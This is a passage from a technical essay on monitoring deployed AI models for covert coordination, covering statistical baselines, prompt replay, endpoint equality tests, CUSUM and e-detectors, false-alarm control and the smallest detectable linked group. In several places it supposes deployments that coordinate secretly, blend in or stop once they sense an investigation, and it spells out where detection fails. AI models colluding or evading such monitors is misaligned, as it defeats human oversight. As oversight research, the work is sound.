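Real links can also inflate a shifted baseline. In gravitational-wave searches, a strong signal in one detector sometimes lines up with noise in the other after the shift, which makes chance coincidences look more frequent than they are. *Systematic errors in estimation of gravitational-wave candidate significance* (2016) considers first removing all the coincidences found in the unshifted data, but this also removes accidental ones, so it can push the baseline too low. Once the LIGO team was confident about the 2015 event, they removed it and recalculated the background for their other candidates. Similarly, an operator who has confirmed one link should remove its outputs from the baseline before judging weaker links.

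### Moving outputs within short intervals

A smaller alteration, called *jitter*, can preserve the effect of a slow news story while destroying fast links. Neuroscientists developed it because nerve cells often become more active together when an animal sees something, whether or not one cell influences another. The method moves each *spike*, a single firing of a cell, by a small random amount. According to *A novel, jitter-based method for detecting and measuring spike synchrony*, this destroys coincidences that depend on precise timing but preserves slower changes in the firing rate, including those the cells share. In the version used in *Analysis of spiking synchrony in visual cortex*, researchers divide the recording into 20-millisecond slots and move each spike to a random point in its own slot, so the number of spikes per slot stays the same.

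For deployments, the slots might last five minutes. The baseline then keeps the effect of an hour-long story, because each output stays within its original slot. If two linked outputs are five seconds apart and the operator moves both at random within their slots, they end up within ten seconds of each other only about 6% of the time. The baseline therefore excludes nearly all of the link, which can then raise an alarm. With 30-second slots, the figure is 47%, and the baseline absorbs almost half of the link. The slots therefore have to be much longer than the delay between linked outputs and much shorter than the story.

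Some shared events are too fast for any slot length to work. If an alert reaches all the deployments at once and 20 of them give the same answer within ten seconds, they form 190 coincident pairs. With five-minute slots, the baseline accounts for only about 12 of these pairs, so the other 178 look like coordination. Trading agents that react to the same price feed would cause this problem all day.

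Jittering also breaks up regular schedules. Two agents that both report exactly on the hour coincide every time, but their jittered copies rarely do. *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations* compared six methods and found that moving spikes individually at random can produce false positives. The most robust was *trial shifting*, which moves all the spikes in one run of an experiment together and so keeps their spacing.

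The table applies these methods to the day with one hour of news. The logs contain 1,139 coincidences, none of which comes from a link. The figures are approximate and are calculated as if the story filled exactly one clock hour.

| Alteration | What it keeps | What it destroys | Expected coincidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each deployment's answers over the day | Output times and favourite answers | All changes of topic | 406 |
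| Shuffle each deployment's answers within the hour | Also topics that last for hours | Faster changes | 1,139 |
| Shuffle deployment names within the hour | All texts and times | Which deployments match each other | 1,139 |
| Shift streams by six hours | Order and spacing within each stream | Anything the streams share at one moment | 374 |
| Shift streams by five minutes | Also most of an hour-long story | Links faster than five minutes | 1,075 |
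| Move outputs within five-minute slots | Changes slower than five minutes | Closer timing, regular schedules | 1,139 |

### Four null models tested on influence campaigns

The only large comparison of such choices on labelled cases of coordination comes from social media. Iannucci and colleagues applied four null models to 26 known information operations, together with control accounts that had posted on the same subjects. They linked accounts that had used the same hashtag, link or mention, replied to the same post or author, or reposted the same post or author. This gave 199 networks, including some that pooled these seven types of action.

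They used the mean gap between actions as their statistic, so the null models differ only in how they generate random times.

- *Uniform by action type* spreads actions evenly over the period in which anyone in the data performed that type of action.
- *Uniform by account* spreads them over the account's own active period.
- *Account activity* keeps the date of each action and draws a new hour from the account's habits on that day of the week.
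- *Item virality* draws new times from the moments at which any account acted on the same item, so a post that was popular for an hour remains popular for that hour.

Each pair of accounts then gets a score of −ln p − 1, where p is its p-value under the null model. Unconnected pairs should have an average score of zero. The table gives the median of this average for control accounts and the mean for accounts that belong to an operation. A network is in the detectable regime if the operation's signal is strong enough for a fast test to find it. The last column gives the method's median F1 for identifying the operation's accounts from a single type of action.

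| Null model | Networks in the detectable regime | Score of control pairs | Score of operation pairs | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform by action type | 84% | 0.055 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Uniform by account | 81% | 0.021 | 2.57 | 0.40 |
| Account activity | 54% | 0.005 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Item virality | 36% | −0.002 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The two uniform models fit ordinary accounts badly. When the researchers fitted a curve to the control pairs' p-values, a parameter that should be 1 came out at 0.37 and 0.36 for these models, compared with 0.74 for account activity. Even a score of 0.055 matters, because small errors add up over many pairs. If the scores of the 780 pairs in the 40-deployment example were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.036. By chance, that average should exceed three standard deviations about once in 740 tests. With an error of 0.055, it would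 do so once in 14 tests, and with an error of 0.005, about once in 470.

The item-virality baseline fits the control accounts best on average, but it also removes most of the coordination signal, with no measurable signal left in half of the networks. For a typical network, the fitted curve implies that a pair of accounts from an operation has a p-value below 0.05 about 5.3% of the time, compared with 5% for an unconnected pair.

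This happens partly because the null model treats an item's popularity as given, even though the operation helps to create it. Suppose a linked group of travel assistants names a town 50 times in one minute, and other assistants name it ten times over the rest of the hour. If a null model draws new times from all 60 mentions, about five out of six will land in that minute, and the burst will look normal. When only two accounts acted on an item, once each, the new times can never be further apart than the real ones, so the p-value is always 1. Many posts and links in the data had only two such accounts, because the control accounts were only a sample. A detector with this null model could not flag a match between the only two assistants that recommend an obscure town, although such matches are the most informative.

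One remedy is to estimate an answer's popularity from the deployments not under suspicion, much as Tieman and Markou estimated agreement from the other models. In the example, the ten outside mentions would give no reason to expect a burst. This method fails when no other deployment gives the answer, unless the operator has another measure of public interest, such as news coverage.

The success of the uniform models may not carry over to language models. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that this success depends on how the data were collected. The control accounts had at most 100 posts each, all from dates on which the operation used the same hashtags. Their active periods were therefore short, so two actions close together looked less remarkable than they did for the operation's accounts, which had longer histories. The platform may also have caught only the operations that made little effort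 to hide their timing. Deployments that try to blend in could be much harder to separate from the rest.

Pooling the seven types of action made the choice of null model matter less. All four models then gave the same regime for 65% of operations, compared with 22% of the networks with a single type of action. But pooling also made the accounts harder to identify. With a search that was given the size of the group, the median F1 was at most 0.19 on pooled networks, compared with 0.37 to 0.69 on single action types in the detectable regime.

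The researchers also tried shuffling the finished scores among the pairs to test whether the densest group they found was denser than chance. This test was far too lenient. Under the account-activity model, 51 networks had too little signal for any test to detect the operation reliably, yet the densest group still passed in 47 of them, and its median F1 was zero.

None of the four models includes both an account's habits and an item's popularity, and Iannucci and colleagues warn that a model with both might absorb even more of the coordination into the baseline. Until someone finds a better compromise, an operator can run a lenient and a strict baseline side by side. A cluster that stands out against both deserves immediate investigation. If it stands out only against the lenient one, the operator should first check whether a shared event explains it.

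### Replaying the prompts

All these baselines rearrange what the deployments actually wrote, so none of them shows what the deployments would have written without contact. To find that out, an operator could extend the investigator's check into a baseline by replaying logged prompts to fresh, isolated copies of the models and counting how often the matches recur. This proposal follows from the opening definition of independence, which holds the prompts fixed, but it is not an established method.

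A detector could continuously replay a sample of outputs. In the 40-deployment example, about 15,600 pairs of outputs from different deployments fall within ten seconds of each other every hour. Suppose the operator picks 1,000 of these pairs, replays both prompts in each pair once and counts the matches. During the news story, the operator should find about 50 matches, give or take 7. This gives a correct baseline of about 780 coincidences an hour, give or take 110, without the operator having to identify the story. In a quiet hour there would be about one match, too few to measure a probability of 0.001 precisely but enough to show that nothing unusual is happening. The replays would add 2,000 model calls an hour to the 2,400 that the deployments already make.

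After an alarm, the operator can replay the prompts behind one cluster many times on copies of the assistants. Suppose four assistants have named the same small town. If the copies name it in half of their replays, the prompts explain the agreement. If they never name it, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of replays. With no mentions in 200 replays, the town's frequency could still be as high as 1.5%. If all 40 deployments had that frequency, an output would end up in a cluster of four on this town by chance about once a day. With no mentions in 2,000 replays, the upper limit is 0.15%, and at that frequency an output would end up in such a cluster about once in 26 years.

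If the logged prompts include messages from other deployments, or an instruction that an advertiser has planted in all four assistants, the copies will repeat the match and the baseline will include matches caused by coordination. The operator should replay the prompts once in full and once with those messages and any suspicious instructions removed. If the match recurs only in the full version, the removed text probably caused it.

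### Checking that the copies are the same

Replay is informative only if the copies behave like the deployed models. Statisticians call the relevant method a *two-sample test*, because it checks whether two sets of samples could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one for model endpoints. The tester sends the same prompts to both several times and calculates

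$$D = s_{\text{deployed}} + s_{\text{copy}} - 2\,s_{\text{between}}.$$

The first two terms are the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt from the same endpoint, and the last is the same average with one answer from each endpoint. If the endpoints behave identically, all three averages should be about equal and D should be near zero. To see how large D can get by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the endpoints and recalculate it. Gao and colleagues measured similarity by counting the positions where two answers had the same token. An operator could instead use the detector's match rule, which would turn the three averages into match probabilities and limit the test to differences that affect the baseline.

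In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected altered models 77.4% of the time in the median case, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The alterations were hidden watermarks and *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save money. The researchers also tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta published. Each check cost less than a dollar. However, passing the test doesn't prove that two endpoints are the same. When the researchers compared characters instead of tokens, as they had to for models with different vocabularies, they detected one common form of quantization only 7% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate.

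Ordinary logs rarely contain several answers to the same prompt, so the operator can't get the first term from them. Instead, the operator has to send a fixed set of test prompts to the deployed endpoint regularly and keep the answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this every few hours. It sends 800 short requests, usually within ten minutes, and compares only the first token of each answer. In controlled tests, it detected a new model, new serving software and quantization at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

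Their monitoring also shows how quickly a replay can go out of date. In November 2025, one provider's version of Kimi K2 changed at nearly every check, while the version run by its developer stayed stable. A month later the system flagged a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. An operator who replays a prompt a day late may be testing a different system under the same name. The replay is more credible if the test answers from just before the cluster match those from the copy.

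Missing context is harder to detect. The answer may have depended on the operator's instructions, stored memories, search results or a web page that has since changed. If the log leaves these out, the copies' outputs will differ from the originals, and the deployments will look linked even if they aren't. The operator can estimate this error by replaying outputs that belong to no cluster. If the copies often fail to reproduce those too, failing to reproduce the cluster is only weak evidence of a link.

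Replaying every prompt would be too expensive. Sending each of the day's 57,600 prompts 2,000 times would take about 115 million calls, whereas replaying four prompts 2,000 times each takes only 8,000. Even those 8,000 calls take time, so the detector has to raise its first alarm from a quicker baseline and use the replay to confirm or withdraw it.

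## Keeping false alarms down when testing never stops

Even with a perfect baseline, a detector that runs continuously will raise false alarms. Suppose it tests each new minute of data and raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05. If none of the deployments are linked, the detector has a 95% chance of raising at least one false alarm in the first hour and will average 72 a day. A stricter threshold only delays false alarms. With a threshold of one in a million, the first comes after 1.9 years on average.

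Operators therefore need a target that takes time into account. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) uses the *average run length*, the mean time to the first alarm when the null model is true. The false alarm rate is its reciprocal, so the 5% test, with an average run length of 20 minutes, raises three false alarms an hour.

A detector with a long average run length can still raise a false alarm early. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that for common detection rules, the time to a false alarm is close to exponentially distributed, so the mean also determines the chance of an early one. With an average run length of 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, the chance of a false alarm is about 10% in the first 1,000 hours and 58% in the first year.

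### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

Testing each hour separately also wastes evidence. In the 40-deployment example, where the baseline is 15.6 pair coincidences an hour, a count of 25 is mildly unusual, but five such hours in a row are extremely unusual. A test that starts afresh each hour never combines those counts. The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) rule, which E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s, accumulates evidence from one hour to the next.

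Ward, Dilillo and colleagues (2022), in *Poisson-FOCuS*, describe a version for counts, which they extend to detect gamma-ray bursts from small satellites. If λ is the expected count and μ is the factor by which a burst would multiply it, a new count x changes the score S to

$$S_{\text{new}} = \max\{0,\; S_{\text{old}} + x\ln\mu - \lambda(\mu-1)\}.$$

The amount added is the log-likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the usual one. The floor at zero prevents a long quiet period from creating a deficit that later evidence would have to overcome.

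With λ = 15.6 and μ = 2, each hour adds x ln 2 − 15.6 to the score. Counts of 23 or more raise the score, and smaller counts lower it. In this table, the true rate doubles at the start of the fourth hour.

| Hour | Coincidences | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | −5.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 16 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 29 | +4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 34 | +8.0 | 12.5 |

If the threshold is ln 10,000, or about 9.2, the alarm comes in the fifth hour. A theorem of Shin and colleagues, explained below, guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 hours at this threshold. The guarantee is conservative, and the true figure here is probably several years.

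When the rate doubles, the score rises by an average of 31.2 × 0.693 − 15.6, or about 6.0, per hour, so it should reach the threshold of 9.2 in roughly 1.5 hours. The actual average is a little over two hours, because the score is updated only once an hour and often overshoots the threshold. A formula from Shin and colleagues gives an upper limit of 2.9 hours.

Ward and colleagues prove that for any test with a fixed window, there is a CUSUM setting that detects everything the window test does. But the setting has to suit the burst. With μ = 2, a 40% rise in the rate lowers the score in an average hour, so the detector may take a very long time to notice it. Ward and colleagues' algorithm covers every value of μ at once, with half the computation needed to check a range of windows. However, Shin and colleagues warn that taking the highest score over many settings generally loses their guarantee,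 while averaging the likelihood ratios keeps it.

### When coincidences come in bursts

The calculation assumes that the hourly counts are independent and Poisson-distributed, and that the operator knows the baseline. Underestimating the baseline can make false alarms much more frequent. If the true baseline is 20 coincidences an hour instead of the assumed 15.6, false alarms occur roughly once a week.

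Pair coincidences also violate the Poisson assumption because they arrive in bursts. A count of 36 in one hour raises the score from zero past the threshold. Seven deployments that give the same answer form 21 pairs, so one such cluster in an otherwise average hour sets off the alarm. By a rough calculation, a shared favourite answer, which raises the standard deviation of the hourly count from 4 to 5.3, would alone cut the average run length from several years to about a month.

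Other kinds of monitoring have the same problem. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) compares Poisson predictions with false alerts in census data, where correlated attributes made the variance 1.22 times the mean. At some thresholds, false alerts were up to 1.56 times as common as predicted. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) deliberately applies Poisson control charts to counts of particles on semiconductor wafers, although the counts do not follow a Poisson distribution. The charts raised alarms even though the mean had changed only mildly, partly because the counts varied more than a Poisson distribution allows.

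An operator can reduce false alarms by counting each cluster once, whatever its size. They can also run the same CUSUM on many shuffled copies of the logs and choose a threshold that gives the intended average run length, though the threshold's accuracy depends on how well the shuffled logs represent normal traffic.

### E-values, e-processes and e-detectors

Another solution is to use evidence that remains valid under repeated testing. An *e-value* is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null model is true. As *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) explains, Markov's inequality then limits the chance of a large value. For example, an e-value reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20.

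It helps to think of a gambler who bets against the null model, starting with one dollar. If the bets are fair or unfavourable under the null model, the gambler can't expect to make money, so a large fortune is evidence that the null model is wrong. The likelihood ratio in the CUSUM example is such a bet. A count of x multiplies the gambler's money by

$$2^x e^{-15.6},$$

which averages exactly 1 when x is Poisson with mean 15.6. A count of 31 multiplies it by about 360, and a count of 16 by 0.011.

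The gambler's money over time is an *e-process*, a sequence whose expected value under the null model is at most 1 whenever one stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the data. By *Ville's inequality*, the chance that an e-process ever reaches 20 under the null model is at most 5%. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 can therefore check it every minute for years and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

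One e-process makes a poor live detector, however. After an ordinary day, the gambler has about e⁻¹¹⁵ dollars left, and a doubled rate would take 19 hours just to restore the original dollar. Shin and colleagues therefore start a new e-process at every step. Their *e-detector* is either the sum of all of these processes or the largest of them. The sum follows

$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1}+1),$$

where L is the factor for the latest hour. Using the largest process gives the CUSUM rule, with the score as its logarithm.

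Each new process adds at most 1 to the expected sum, so the expected sum at the first alarm is at most the expected number of hours until that alarm. If the alarm goes off when the sum reaches 10,000, the expected wait is at least 10,000 hours. The same guarantee holds for an alarm based on the largest process (CUSUM), because the largest process can't exceed the sum. At the same threshold, the sum raises its alarm no later than CUSUM does, so Shin and colleagues recommend the sum unless the operator knows enough about ordinary traffic to lower CUSUM's threshold.

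The proof doesn't need a Poisson distribution. The null model can be *composite*, meaning that it includes many possible distributions, and the average run length is then at least 10,000 hours under every one of them. For example, an operator might assume only that the expected share of the 780 pairs that coincide in a given hour is at most 2%, whatever happened before. If X is the actual share, the factor

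$$L = \frac{X}{0.02}$$

averages at most 1, however the pairs depend on each other. Bursts no longer matter as long as the mean stays within the limit. A news story that raises the mean above 2% would still set off an alarm.

This weaker assumption makes detection slower. If the share doubles to 4%, the factor is 2, and the sum takes 13 hours to grow from zero to 10,000, compared with about two hours for CUSUM. It takes longer because the null model now includes deployments that coincide at 4% in half of all hours and not at all in the others, and ruling this out requires a long run of hours at 4%.

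The operator also still has to know the 2% limit. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes this requirement. Its detector raises an alarm only when no single unchanging distribution in the allowed class fits the data well. With a threshold of A, the detector's average run length is at least A, and its chance of a false alarm in the first m steps is at most m/A. But it detects only changes, so deployments that have coordinated from the first day look like an unusual but stable baseline.

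Some operators might want to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm. Both papers describe how to do this by giving each new e-process a smaller starting weight than the last, so that all the weights add up to at most 1. A process that starts after 10,000 hours then has a weight below 1/10,000. In the Poisson example, making up for this small weight takes at least 1.5 hours of doubled traffic, and the delay grows with the logarithm of the elapsed time.

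Leshin and colleagues already use e-values in language model monitoring to combine the p-values from repeated endpoint checks. They recorded no false changes in their controlled tests, but they did not test the method on links between deployments.

### Testing every pair

Monitoring the 780 pairs separately makes false alarms more likely. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in one round to at most 5%, each pair needs a p-value of at most 0.05/780, or about 0.000064. Since R random replicates can't give a p-value below 1/(R + 1), each pair needs at least 15,599 replicates. The detector can use each shuffled copy of the whole log for all the pairs, which saves a lot of computation. But if it tests every pair each hour and applies the correction to a whole year, each test needs about 137 million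 replicates.

E-detectors don't need these replicates when the operator has a suitable null model. Shin and colleagues show that the average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, even if they depend on each other. The operator can therefore average the 780 detectors and raise an alarm at 10,000. If only one pair is linked, its detector has to reach 7.8 million to trigger the alarm.

Suppose a pair that normally coincides 0.02 times an hour starts to share one extra answer every hour. A CUSUM tuned to that change rises by 3.9 with each coincidence and falls by 1 every hour. It would reach its threshold in about three hours if it were the only one running, and in about five if it were one of 780.

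Another approach is to allow some false alarms but limit their share. The *false discovery rate* is the expected fraction of alarms that are false, counted as zero when there are no alarms. For a batch of tests, *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* describes the *e-BH* procedure of Wang and Ramdas, which works however the tests depend on one another. With 780 pairs and a target of 10%, a pair needs an e-value of at least 7,800 to raise an alarm alone, but only 780 if ten pairs raise alarms together.

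A live detector must decide about each test before it sees the later ones. In many *online* procedures, each test uses up some of the permitted error and each discovery restores some. According to *e-GAI* (2025), a broad family of these procedures is guaranteed to meet its error target only when the p-values are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence, and these conditions rarely hold in practice. In the 40-deployment example, tests of pairs that share a deployment are clearly dependent, as are tests of overlapping periods.

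*e-GAI* cites an alternative called *e-LOND*, which uses e-values and allows any dependence between tests. The operator assigns each test a fraction of the target error rate in advance, and the procedure multiplies that fraction by one more than the number of alarms so far. If the fraction for test t is 1/(t(t + 1)) and the target is 10%, the hundredth test needs an e-value of at least 101,000 to raise an alarm when there have been no earlier alarms, or 10,100 when there have been nine.

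The multiplier helps little if real links are rare. If hourly tests on 780 pairs raise no alarm for a day, the same rule then requires an e-value of about 3.5 billion. Fractions that fall more slowly would help, but they still have to add up to at most 1. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) studies ways to make such methods more sensitive. It also cites versions for local dependence and for "decaying memory", in which old discoveries gradually lose their influence.

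Even under a valid procedure, false alarms can come in groups. If three deployments happen to favour the same answer for an hour, all three of their pairs may raise alarms. A 10% target for the false discovery rate applies on average, and the share of false alarms can vary widely from week to week. There might be no false alarms for months, then a day when every alarm is false. Online control of the false discovery rate suits an operator who receives many real discoveries. For rare events, the average run length is easier to interpret and plan around.

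### Baselines that drift

All of these thresholds depend on a baseline that may change with the season, the day of the week or the model. Health agencies have decades of experience with this problem. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey et al., 2019) reports that Public Health England analysed more than 12,000 series of counts every day. A 1% false alarm rate per test would produce about 120 false alarms a day.

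One of the agency's methods, *Farrington Flexible*, predicts this week's count from the past few years, usually five. It fits a long-term trend and a seasonal pattern, and allows the counts to vary more than a Poisson distribution would. It also gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, so that old outbreaks don't raise the baseline. The alarm depends on

$$\frac{\text{observed}-\text{expected}}{\text{upper limit}-\text{expected}},$$

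and goes off when this ratio reaches 1.

Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, tested 21 methods on simulated weekly data. The table gives their results for five. The intended false alarm rate was 0.5% per week for all five except CUSUM, whose default settings have no target rate.

| Method | False alarms per outbreak-free week | Outbreaks detected | Alarm weeks that were real |
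|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Farrington | 1.0% | 43.3% | 58.3% |
| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 56.9% | 45.0% |
| Seasonal regression, negative binomial | 0.7% | 44.8% | 68.4% |
| Seasonal regression, Poisson | 3.3% | 67.8% | 42.3% |
| CUSUM, default settings | 44.0% | 80.5% | 9.5% |

The two seasonal regressions differ only in the distribution they assume, and assuming Poisson rather than negative binomial counts made false alarms nearly five times as common. The comparison somewhat favours the negative binomial method, because the simulated counts came from that distribution. CUSUM's poor result probably has more to do with its settings than with the method, since a version that estimated its baseline by regression did no better. An operator should measure the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic before relying on a default threshold in any software.

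For deployments, a similar method could compare each hour with the same hour in previous weeks. But few deployments have five years of comparable history, because their models change too often, sometimes without notice. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin reports several undisclosed changes to models served through APIs. In another case, which the provider had announced, requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters went to a different model with 14 billion. After such a change, the detector will be less reliable until there is enough data for a new baseline.

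### Recurrence intervals

Health departments often express a p-value as a *recurrence interval*, which is 1/p multiplied by the time between analyses. With daily analyses, p = 0.01 gives an interval of 100 days, meaning a result this unusual should occur by chance once every 100 days on average.

*Simulation of Legionnaires' disease prospective spatiotemporal cluster detection, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, USA* (Orkis, Peterson and colleagues, 2018) compared thresholds of 20, 100 and 365 days. The 20-day threshold is equivalent to p < 0.05 with no adjustment for daily testing. It detected simulated outbreaks sooner but gave more false positives, and the researchers considered 100 days the best compromise. None of the thresholds detected an outbreak of ten cases spread over 163 days.

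New York City used the 100-day threshold for 38 daily analyses of 35 diseases. Greene, Peterson and colleagues (2016), in *Daily Reportable Disease Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection, New York City, New York, USA*, report 28 distinct signals in a year, which staff considered a reasonable number to investigate. A 30-day threshold would have produced about 70 signals a year, and a 365-day threshold about 18. One signal, with an interval of 500 days, revealed the start of a large outbreak of Legionnaires' disease three days before staff noticed the increase themselves.

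The 38 daily analyses should pass a 100-day threshold by chance about 139 times a year. The department counted only 28 signals, partly because a cluster can remain significant for many days but was counted once, and partly because rare diseases produced few signals or none. A recurrence interval is therefore only a rough guide to how many separate alarms people will have to investigate.

The interval is also a poor guide to how important a cluster is. Greene and colleagues describe a cluster of intestinal infections with an interval of 1,000 days, the longest that their 999 shuffles allowed. The cases were six members of one household who had caught the infection while travelling, and the department took no action.

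### How many alarms are real

The share of real alarms depends on how often real events happen. Suppose a detector raises one false alarm every 48 days, the earlier rate for clusters of four, and detects 80% of true events. If there is one true event a year, it will raise 7.6 false alarms and 0.8 real ones a year on average. Only about one alarm in ten is real:

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+7.6} \approx 0.095.$$

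A naval site in *Assessing 3 Outbreak Detection Algorithms in an Electronic Syndromic Surveillance System* shows the same effect. Over three years, the algorithms detected the site's one true outbreak and correctly raised no alarm 97.4% of the time, but only 20% of their alarms were real.

It is sometimes impossible to tell whether an alarm is false. *Multistate analysis of prospective Legionnaires' disease cluster detection using SaTScan, 2011–2015* reports 39 signals at p < 0.05 across ten American states, none of which matched a cluster that health departments had found by other means. Many were probably false, but the departments could also have missed some real clusters. False alarms would be even harder to identify with a detector of linked deployments, because no one knows how often true events occur.

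A high detection rate alone doesn't show that a detector works. *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting* includes a generator that raised alarms at random, with a 20% chance each week. It caught 90% of the malaria events, and 17% of its alarms were real. One version of the Farrington method caught all the events, but only 26% of its alarms were real. Anyone testing a detector should compare it with random alarms raised at about the same rate.

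### Screening first and confirming later

An operator can start with a sensitive test that takes little compute, and run a slower test only after an alarm. Ward and colleagues describe this approach for satellites, where sending data to Earth is expensive. After detecting a possible burst, the satellite can check the burst's shape before transmitting anything. At Public Health England, staff assessed the risk after each statistical alarm and acted on only some of the alarms.

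Suppose the second test passes 90% of real alarms and 5% of false ones. For the detector with one false alarm every 48 days, the table shows the share of alarms that are real before and after this test.

| True events | Real alarms after the screen | Real alarms after confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| One a month | 56% | 96% |
| One a year | 9.5% | 65% |
| One in ten years | 1% | 16% |

Confirmation reduces the share of true events detected from 80% to 72%. The operator can recover some of the missed events by lowering the first threshold, as long as the second test can handle the extra alarms.

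The second test has to use fresh data. If the screen flags a pair for having three coincidences in an hour, testing that hour again will find the same three, even if they were luck. Over the following 24 hours, an unlinked pair should have only about 0.5 coincidences, and has about a one in 7,000 chance of reaching five. A pair that shares an extra answer every hour will have about 24. An e-process that starts at 1 after the alarm also works well. If the operator confirms the alarm when the e-process reaches 20, an unlinked pair has at most a 5% chance of being wrongly confirmed, however long the operator watches.

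Before collecting more data after an alarm, the operator can check whether one of the models has changed. A change just before the alarm may mean that the baseline is out of date. Chauvin's cheapest method for detecting changes costs about $0.14 a year for hourly checks of GPT-4.1, but it works only when the provider reveals the probabilities the model assigns to words.

Waiting for more coincidences doesn't work if the deployments act together only once, or if they stop when they detect an investigation. A day without further coincidences is therefore weak evidence that the first cluster occurred by chance. Replaying the prompts can instead supply fresh outputs for the second test. If the possible harm is serious, the operator may need to restrict the deployments temporarily while that test runs.

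## How much data and access detection needs

A detector can find links only between deployments whose outputs it can compare. The number of outputs it needs depends on how many deployments are linked, how strongly they are linked, and how many unlinked deployments are mixed in with them.

### The smallest group a detector can find

The scores for all pairs of deployments can be arranged in a square table, with a row and a column for each deployment. Iannucci and colleagues score each pair as −ln p − 1, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for unconnected pairs. If k of the n deployments are linked, the average score of the pairs within that group rises to μ, the *signal strength*. These scores would form a visible block if the group's rows and columns were next to each other, but the group's members aren't known in advance. Statisticians call the task of finding the group the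 *planted-block* problem.

The simplest test adds up all the scores. A thousand deployments form 499,500 pairs, so chance gives the total a standard deviation of about 707. A linked group of 50 contains 1,225 of those pairs, and a signal of 0.58 is enough to raise the total by one standard deviation. A group of 10 contains only 45 pairs and would need a signal of 15.7. In general, the boundary for this test is

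$$\mu_{\text{sum}}=\frac{\sqrt{2n(n-1)}}{k(k-1)}.$$

For small groups, a *spectral test* does better. It looks for the weighting of the deployments that makes the weighted total of their scores as large as possible. Members of a linked group get large weights because they all score highly with one another. In mathematical terms, the test uses the table's largest eigenvalue, and its boundary is

$$\mu_{\text{spec}}=\frac{\sqrt n}{k-1}.$$

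For 10 linked deployments among 1,000, that is 3.5. An exhaustive search could in principle find weaker signals by checking every possible group. But there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, and checking a billion a second would take eight million years. There is also a limit that no amount of computing can overcome, which for large n is approximately

$$\mu_{\text{IT}}=\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(n/k)}{k-1}},\ \frac{\sqrt2\,n}{k^2}\right\}.$$

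Below this threshold, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing the group add up to at least 34% for any test. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would therefore miss at least 29% of such groups.

Iannucci and colleagues call detection *impossible* below this limit, *easy* above the lower of the other two boundaries, and *hard* in between. The table shows where each regime begins for 1,000 deployments. The last column converts the signal into a typical p-value for a linked pair. For an unlinked pair, the typical p-value would be 0.37.

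| Linked deployments | Impossible below | Easy above | Typical p-value at the easy boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 1.7 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.3 |

(For the group of 10 the approximation is rough, and an exact calculation gives 0.84 instead of 1.0.)

Correlation in a group of 50 models can be detected even when no single pair looks suspicious. A p-value of 0.2 is weak evidence for one pair, but a slight shift in the same direction across 1,225 pairs is detectable. In a group of 10, which has only 45 pairs, nearly every pair has to look suspicious on its own.

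At the sum test's boundary for "easy" detection, however, the total has moved by only one standard deviation, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the group about a quarter of the time. A detector that tests continuously needs a far stricter threshold and therefore a stronger signal. For groups smaller than √n, about 32 here, "hard" means only that these two tests fail, and nobody has ruled out a better one.

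An operator can often strengthen the signal by waiting. Suppose each pair normally coincides 0.02 times an hour, and each pair in the linked group shares one extra answer every ten hours. If the detector scores a pair by how many standard deviations its count lies above the expected number, the signal after h hours is

$$\frac{0.1\,h}{\sqrt{0.02\,h}}\approx 0.71\sqrt h.$$

A group of 50 reaches the easy boundary after about 40 minutes, and a group of 10 after about 25 hours. Varied wording or timing weakens the signal, so the detector needs a larger group or a longer record.

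Waiting for more data doesn't help detect a group that acts together only once. With 100 random replicates, a single shared item can't have a p-value below 1/101, so it scores at most 3.62. A group of ten among 1,000 deployments would barely pass the boundary of 3.5, even if all 45 pairs had that p-value. With 10,000 replicates, the maximum score for one item would be 8.2.

### How well the boundaries predicted recovery

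The boundaries predicted well which of the 26 labelled influence campaigns the methods could recover. This table gives the results under the null model that spreads actions evenly over each account's active period. One other network had no measurable signal.

| Regime | Networks | Median F1, group size given | Median F1, group size not given | Networks with a group denser than chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
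| Easy | 162 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 157 |
| Hard | 26 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 24 |
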